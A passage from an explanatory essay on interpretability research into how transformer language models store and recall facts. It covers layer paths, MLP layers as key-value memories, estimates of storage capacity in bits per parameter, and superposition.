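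They then looked for layers that the subject's state could skip. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's state directly from one layer to a later one and filled the layers in between with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", Merkel's state could skip those layers. By repeating this, they found a short path of layers that was enough to produce the right answer.

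The paths contained 5.9 steps on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step, so a fact rarely depends on a single layer. The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama, because 78.6% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama.

When Hochman and colleagues allowed the path to end later in the network, they found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path could be joined to the later part of the other. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not use the alternatives in a normal run.

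The model might also store the fact only once, even if two paths lead to the answer. The experiment changes only how the model processes the subject's tokens and leaves every layer intact at the end of the prompt. If both paths merely identify Merkel well enough, the same later weights could supply "German" in both cases, and the redundancy might be in recognizing Merkel rather than in storing her language. Hochman and colleagues tried to read the subject's name from the states along each path and succeeded in only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. But a state can identify a person even if this method can't recover the full name from it.

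They suggest that their results explain why edits work in places that causal tracing doesn't pick out, since an edit can succeed at any necessary stage of processing. This is probably only part of the explanation. ROME also works in layers near the top of GPT-J. If that model finishes processing the subject as early as these newer ones do, those layers are unlikely to be necessary stages, and edits there must have overridden the answer.

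Attribution graphs, which map the transcoder features behind an answer, give a more detailed view of newer models. When Friedman and Song changed a single feature in Gemma-2-2B, the answer rarely changed much, but changing a group of features had a clear effect. They attribute this to the transcoder splitting a concept among several features, so some of the apparent spread of a fact across features may come from the transcoder rather than the model. The graphs also show features that stand in for the MLP layers but don't show attention heads as separate components, so they are poor evidence of how much each contributes to recall.

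### What the last MLP layer does

The last MLP layer in GPT-2 Small does not seem to supply the answer to most factual prompts. Balogh tested it on 160 of them. He left out a few dozen neurons that seemed to regulate the output, added up the contributions of the remaining 3,040 or so, and looked at which words they promoted. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 of the 160 prompts, and its median rank was 1,905th.

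The successes were mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly amplifies or suppresses predictions that attention has already put in the stream.

The layer's effect on ordinary text fits this description, as it seems to help most when the prediction is still uncertain after the earlier layers. Balogh identified seven neurons whose combined activity indicates how predictable the next word is. The layer raised the probability of the correct next word by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of these neurons was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were.

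The test with 160 prompts is difficult for the MLP layer to pass, because the layer must be able to name the answer alone. In the made-up example about Australia, the MLP layers raise Canberra's score no more than London's and would fail a strict version of the test, even though they help Canberra outscore Sydney. The evidence that attention supplies the facts is also weak, since removing attention heads lowered the probability of the right answers by only 1.4 points.

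Balogh doesn't extend his conclusion to all MLP layers. He found no comparable organization in the other eleven layers of GPT-2 Small, and he accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers. His result is therefore consistent with the model looking up facts in early MLP layers.

### Three ways for recall to be distributed

Recall is most concentrated by token position. The last token of the subject and the last token of the prompt matter far more than the others. But this doesn't narrow down which weights are involved.

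Extraction can also be quite concentrated for a single kind of question. One attention head did much of the extraction when the question was which sport an athlete plays, although Geva and colleagues found answers in the weights of about 150 heads across all relations in GPT-2 XL. Recognizing a famous person sometimes depends heavily on one neuron, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers have had the most trouble tracing the lookup itself to specific components.

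"Distributed" can mean that several layers contribute, that many neurons within a layer contribute, or that both attention heads and MLP layers contribute. None of these implies the others, since a fact could depend on one neuron in each of five layers or on a thousand neurons in one layer. The athletes' sports involve several MLP layers and many neurons, but extracting them relies largely on one head. In the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues studied, early attention also had a strong effect, so a search limited to MLP layers could miss part of the process.

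Testing one layer at a time may miss a lookup that takes five layers, and testing one neuron at a time may miss a fact spread across many neurons, even if they are all in the same layer. If attention selects different neurons for different wordings, as the work on query localization proposes, even a thorough search with a single prompt will find only some of them.

How to interpret an ablation also depends on whether the parts that contribute to recall work in sequence or can substitute for one another. Cutting the connections between MLP layers in Pythia-2.8B damaged recall of athletes' sports, so those layers work at least partly in sequence. The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen look more like substitutes. Ablating one part would make a fact recalled in sequence look more localized than it is, and could entirely miss parts that have substitutes. Neither case shows whether the model also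 uses the same weights for other facts.

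## How many facts can a model hold, and must they share weights?

If a model knows far more facts than it has neurons, most of those facts can't have neurons of their own. Experiments on single facts don't settle whether this is so, because they test only a tiny part of what a model knows. Estimating how much a model can store gives a partial answer and doesn't require looking inside it.

### A rough count for GPT-2 XL

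GPT-2 XL has about 1.56 billion parameters, or weights, and 307,200 neurons (6,400 in each of 48 layers). Experiments on smaller models suggest that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, which would be about 3 billion bits for GPT-2 XL. A fact that picks out one of about a thousand equally likely answers takes 10 bits. At that rate, the model could hold about 300 million facts, or roughly a thousand per neuron.

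The result is similar for the MLP layers alone. A neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 weights in its key and 1,600 in its value. At 2 bits per weight, they can hold 6,400 bits, enough for 640 facts of 10 bits each. A neuron used for only one fact would hold 10 bits in 3,200 weights.

These figures are upper bounds because they assume that every fact appeared often enough in training for the model to store it at the full rate, and that the model uses all its capacity for facts. A real model also needs weights for grammar, spelling and whatever else helps it predict text. But the argument holds even if the model stores far fewer facts. If GPT-2 XL used only 1% of its capacity for facts, it would still hold about 3 million, or ten per neuron. The figure of 10 bits per fact is only a convention, and many facts need fewer. For example, a model that can guess a person's nationality from the name needs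 few bits to store it.

The count still allows each fact to have its own combination of neurons. The 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so two facts can depend on different sets even though every neuron in each set also serves other facts. The count also allows exceptions, because a model could have a separate neuron for each of a few thousand famous people, as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B suggest, and still have nearly all its neurons left for everything else.

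### Measuring bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) arrived at the figure of 2 bits by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's gender, date of birth, city of birth, university, major and employer at random. A model can't work out random facts from one another, so it has to store them, and the number of bits they take is known exactly. A date of birth takes 16 bits, one of 300 universities takes about 8 and gender takes 1. The six attributes together take 47.6 bits, an average of about 8 each, and the names take a few more.

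To measure how much a model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li looked only at its errors on names and attributes, ignoring the sentences around them. They calculated

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 \frac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2 \frac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how uncertain the model still is about a name and about a person's attributes. If the model knows all the attributes, $p_2$ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess, the second term is zero.

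After training on each fact 1,000 times, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none exceeded 2.3. Their depth and width made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Making seven eighths of the training text junk cut what these models stored about the people to a twentieth. With 1,000 appearances per fact, the same share of junk reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Much of the web is junk in this sense, so a model trained on it probably stores rare facts at well below 2 bits per parameter.

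Allen-Zhu and Li also removed all the MLP layers from some models. With 1,000 presentations, these models still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter. Attention layers can therefore hold facts just as densely, though this doesn't show that they do when MLP layers are available. With 100 presentations, removing the MLP layers reduced the number of bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

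Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, with a different definition. They say that a model has memorized a text to the extent that someone who has the model can encode the text in fewer bits. From this they subtract whatever a reference model could predict from general knowledge of language:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \text{reference}) - H(x \mid \text{reference, model})$$

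Here $H$ is the length of the shortest encoding of $x$, which they estimate from the models' probabilities. By this definition, a model that completes a sum correctly hasn't necessarily memorized it.

To measure capacity, the researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information. The models stored more as the dataset grew, until they plateaued. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage. On real text, once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about particular texts and learned more patterns that it could reuse across texts.

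The two figures measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues count every token of a fixed string, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which their models had to extract from varied sentences and which someone could later ask about. The lower figure is therefore better for counting facts.

The constant also depends on the task and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorize random labels, although capacity again grew roughly in proportion to model size. Even at that rate, GPT-2 XL could store about 400 ten-bit facts per neuron.

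There are also more than enough facts to fill a model of ordinary size, so it would benefit from packing them tightly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, after 100 passes through it.

### More features than dimensions

A model that packs facts tightly uses the same neurons for many of them, and it can do so without hopelessly confusing them. Neural networks often represent a feature of the input as a direction in a vector space. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions.

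In their simplest example, a network must pass five features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features are usually all present, it keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five and arranges them at the corners of a pentagon.

This geometry works better when features are rare. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is present. Reading the vector along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them. The same filter removes both real features and leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are infrequent when features are rare, and the overlaps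 are much smaller with thousands of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it's very unclear how far their small networks resemble real ones. But facts are good candidates for superposition, since a typical sentence involves only a few of the millions a model may know. The Google DeepMind team that studied how models recall athletes' sports chose the task to understand facts stored in superposition.

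*Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network in which neurons jointly recognize famous names. In an example with eight famous people, each person has a three-digit binary code, shared by their first name and surname. Babe and Ruth might both have the code 000, and Michael and Jordan 111. For each digit, one neuron responds if both names have a 1 there and another responds if both have a 0, which makes six neurons. A famous name activates exactly three of them. A mixture such as "Babe Jordan" activates at most two, because the two codes differ in at least one digit. Each neuron responds to half of the famous people, so the network recognizes Michael Jordan by a combination of neurons, with no single neuron dedicated to him. The same scheme would need only twelve neurons for 64 people.

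### How to build an MLP layer that stores facts

This network only answers yes or no. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that shared weights can also store facts with many possible answers. They started with the linear associative memory, the single matrix behind ROME, in which overlapping keys interfere with one another's outputs. If the keys are random vectors and the output only has to be closer to the right answer than to any other, this interference does little harm. A matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can then store nearly $d^2$ pairs, compared with $d$ if the keys have to be perpendicular. For an MLP layer, the number of pairs also grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

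Their results don't favor MLP layers over attention. They proved that a one-layer transformer can recall all its facts if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. When they trained such networks on 1,024 random facts, many ways of dividing the weights between the two worked almost perfectly, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and the relation.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a more efficient recipe. (A Hebbian memory adds up products of keys and values, as Kohonen's matrix does.) They use an MLP layer with a gate but no other non-linear function:

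$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied, so each entry of $\phi(x)$ is the activation of one neuron. The matrices $A$ and $G$ contain random numbers and have nothing to do with the facts. The facts are all in the output matrix, which is a sum over the $F$ facts with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$:

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top$$

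Putting the two together gives

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

With suitable scaling, the dot product in brackets is approximately $(k_i \cdot x)^2$. Squaring reduces leakage, since an overlap of 0.1 between two keys becomes 0.01. When $x$ is one of the stored keys, its own value gets a weight of about 1, and the other facts add a little noise. The lead of the right answer over any other is at least about

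$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ is a constant. The lead stays positive if $md$, and with it the number of weights, grows in proportion to $F \log F$. No method could manage with slower growth, because choosing among $F$ answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits per fact.

If a layer with 400 neurons and 100 dimensions stores 1,000 facts, then when the model looks up one fact, each of the others typically adds about $1/\sqrt{400} \times 1/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$ to the score of a rival answer, with a random sign. These contributions partly cancel, so 1,000 of them typically add up to only about 0.16. The right answer has a score of about 1, so it should almost always score highest, even though the layer has fewer than half as many neurons as facts. Each neuron's value is a mixture of all 1,000 answers, so switching off one neuron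 would remove about 1/400 of the score of every right answer and would probably delete none of the facts.

Garcia and colleagues tested several versions of the recipe. The best one fits all the matrices to the facts instead of choosing $A$ and $G$ at random. It needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' MLP construction for the same number of facts, but still 6 to 10 times more than an MLP layer trained in the usual way.

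They also put such layers into one-layer transformers, which had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and then give its value. Attention delivers only an approximate version of the key, so a layer had to score the right answer clearly higher than the others when given the exact key. In this setting, the best version needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained layer.

In another experiment, a small transformer learned to write sentences about books while a frozen MLP layer supplied the authors' names. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the authors by training a new layer on the revised list and swapping it in. This method's overall editing score was 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried. Perplexity on the other words rose by only 2%. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), an earlier version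 of this work, swapping in a layer with an entirely different list of authors raised the error on the other words by about 3%. The whole layer is a separate store of facts in these models, but only because the researchers designed them that way.

### Separate neurons for each pair

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that an MLP layer can also have neurons with separate jobs. They construct a layer with three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer. One responds to the subject and the relation and produces the answer, another responds to the subject and the answer and produces the relation, and the third responds to the answer and the relation and produces the subject. Each fact in this layer therefore has identifiable neurons, and the layer can also recall the fact in reverse, from answer to subject.

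But the design is wasteful, needing 3 million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. Huang and colleagues chose it because perpendicular vectors and separate neurons simplify their proofs. They note that overlapping vectors would allow a far smaller layer.

Both kinds of layer are key-value memories. In the shared design, the entries are still facts, but no single neuron holds one, so a search for the neuron behind a particular fact finds nothing.

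### What training does

These constructions show what an MLP layer can do but don't establish what training makes it do. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as an adjusted Hebbian memory of a set of examples. This result holds whatever the layer has learned, as do the other key-value formulas for an MLP layer. Their analysis covers constructed layers in one-layer transformers, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use similar memories.

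Trained neurons also differ from the random ones in the recipe. Arora and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's computations about as compactly with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which would be surprising if every neuron mixed unrelated facts at random. A neuron can be used for hundreds of facts and still be informative if those facts have something in common, such as having a capital city as the answer.

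Small trained networks can even keep their facts entirely outside the MLP layer. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts. For 49,920 facts, 19 dimensions were enough, so the MLP layer had only 76 neurons. The required width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that language models may be able to hold much more than earlier studies estimated.

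Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, but the network's attention and MLP layers have only 4,617 parameters together. To store them all there, the layers would need to fit about 150 bits into each parameter, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. Most of the information must therefore be in the table of token vectors, which has a row for each of the 16,640 entities and makes up 99% of the network. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger datasets, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li.

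*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* shows that the MLP layer in such a network can learn to select an answer from the subject's vector rather than store the original facts. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, froze its MLP layer, and then changed the subjects' vectors to encode the answers to new, made-up facts. The frozen layer often picked out the right answer without further training.

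GPT-2 XL can't rely on its token vectors to the same extent, because they make up only about 5% of its parameters and a name like "Space Needle" has no vector of its own until attention has combined its tokens. A similar vector could form in later layers, and there is some evidence that it does. The same researchers trained linear probes to extract answers from the state at the subject's last token in five language models. On a scale where 1 means the right word always ranks first, the probes for facts about people averaged 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 on the token vectors. But probes can't show whether a model uses the information they extract, and any facts that appear only after the first layers must come from those layers' attention or MLP weights.
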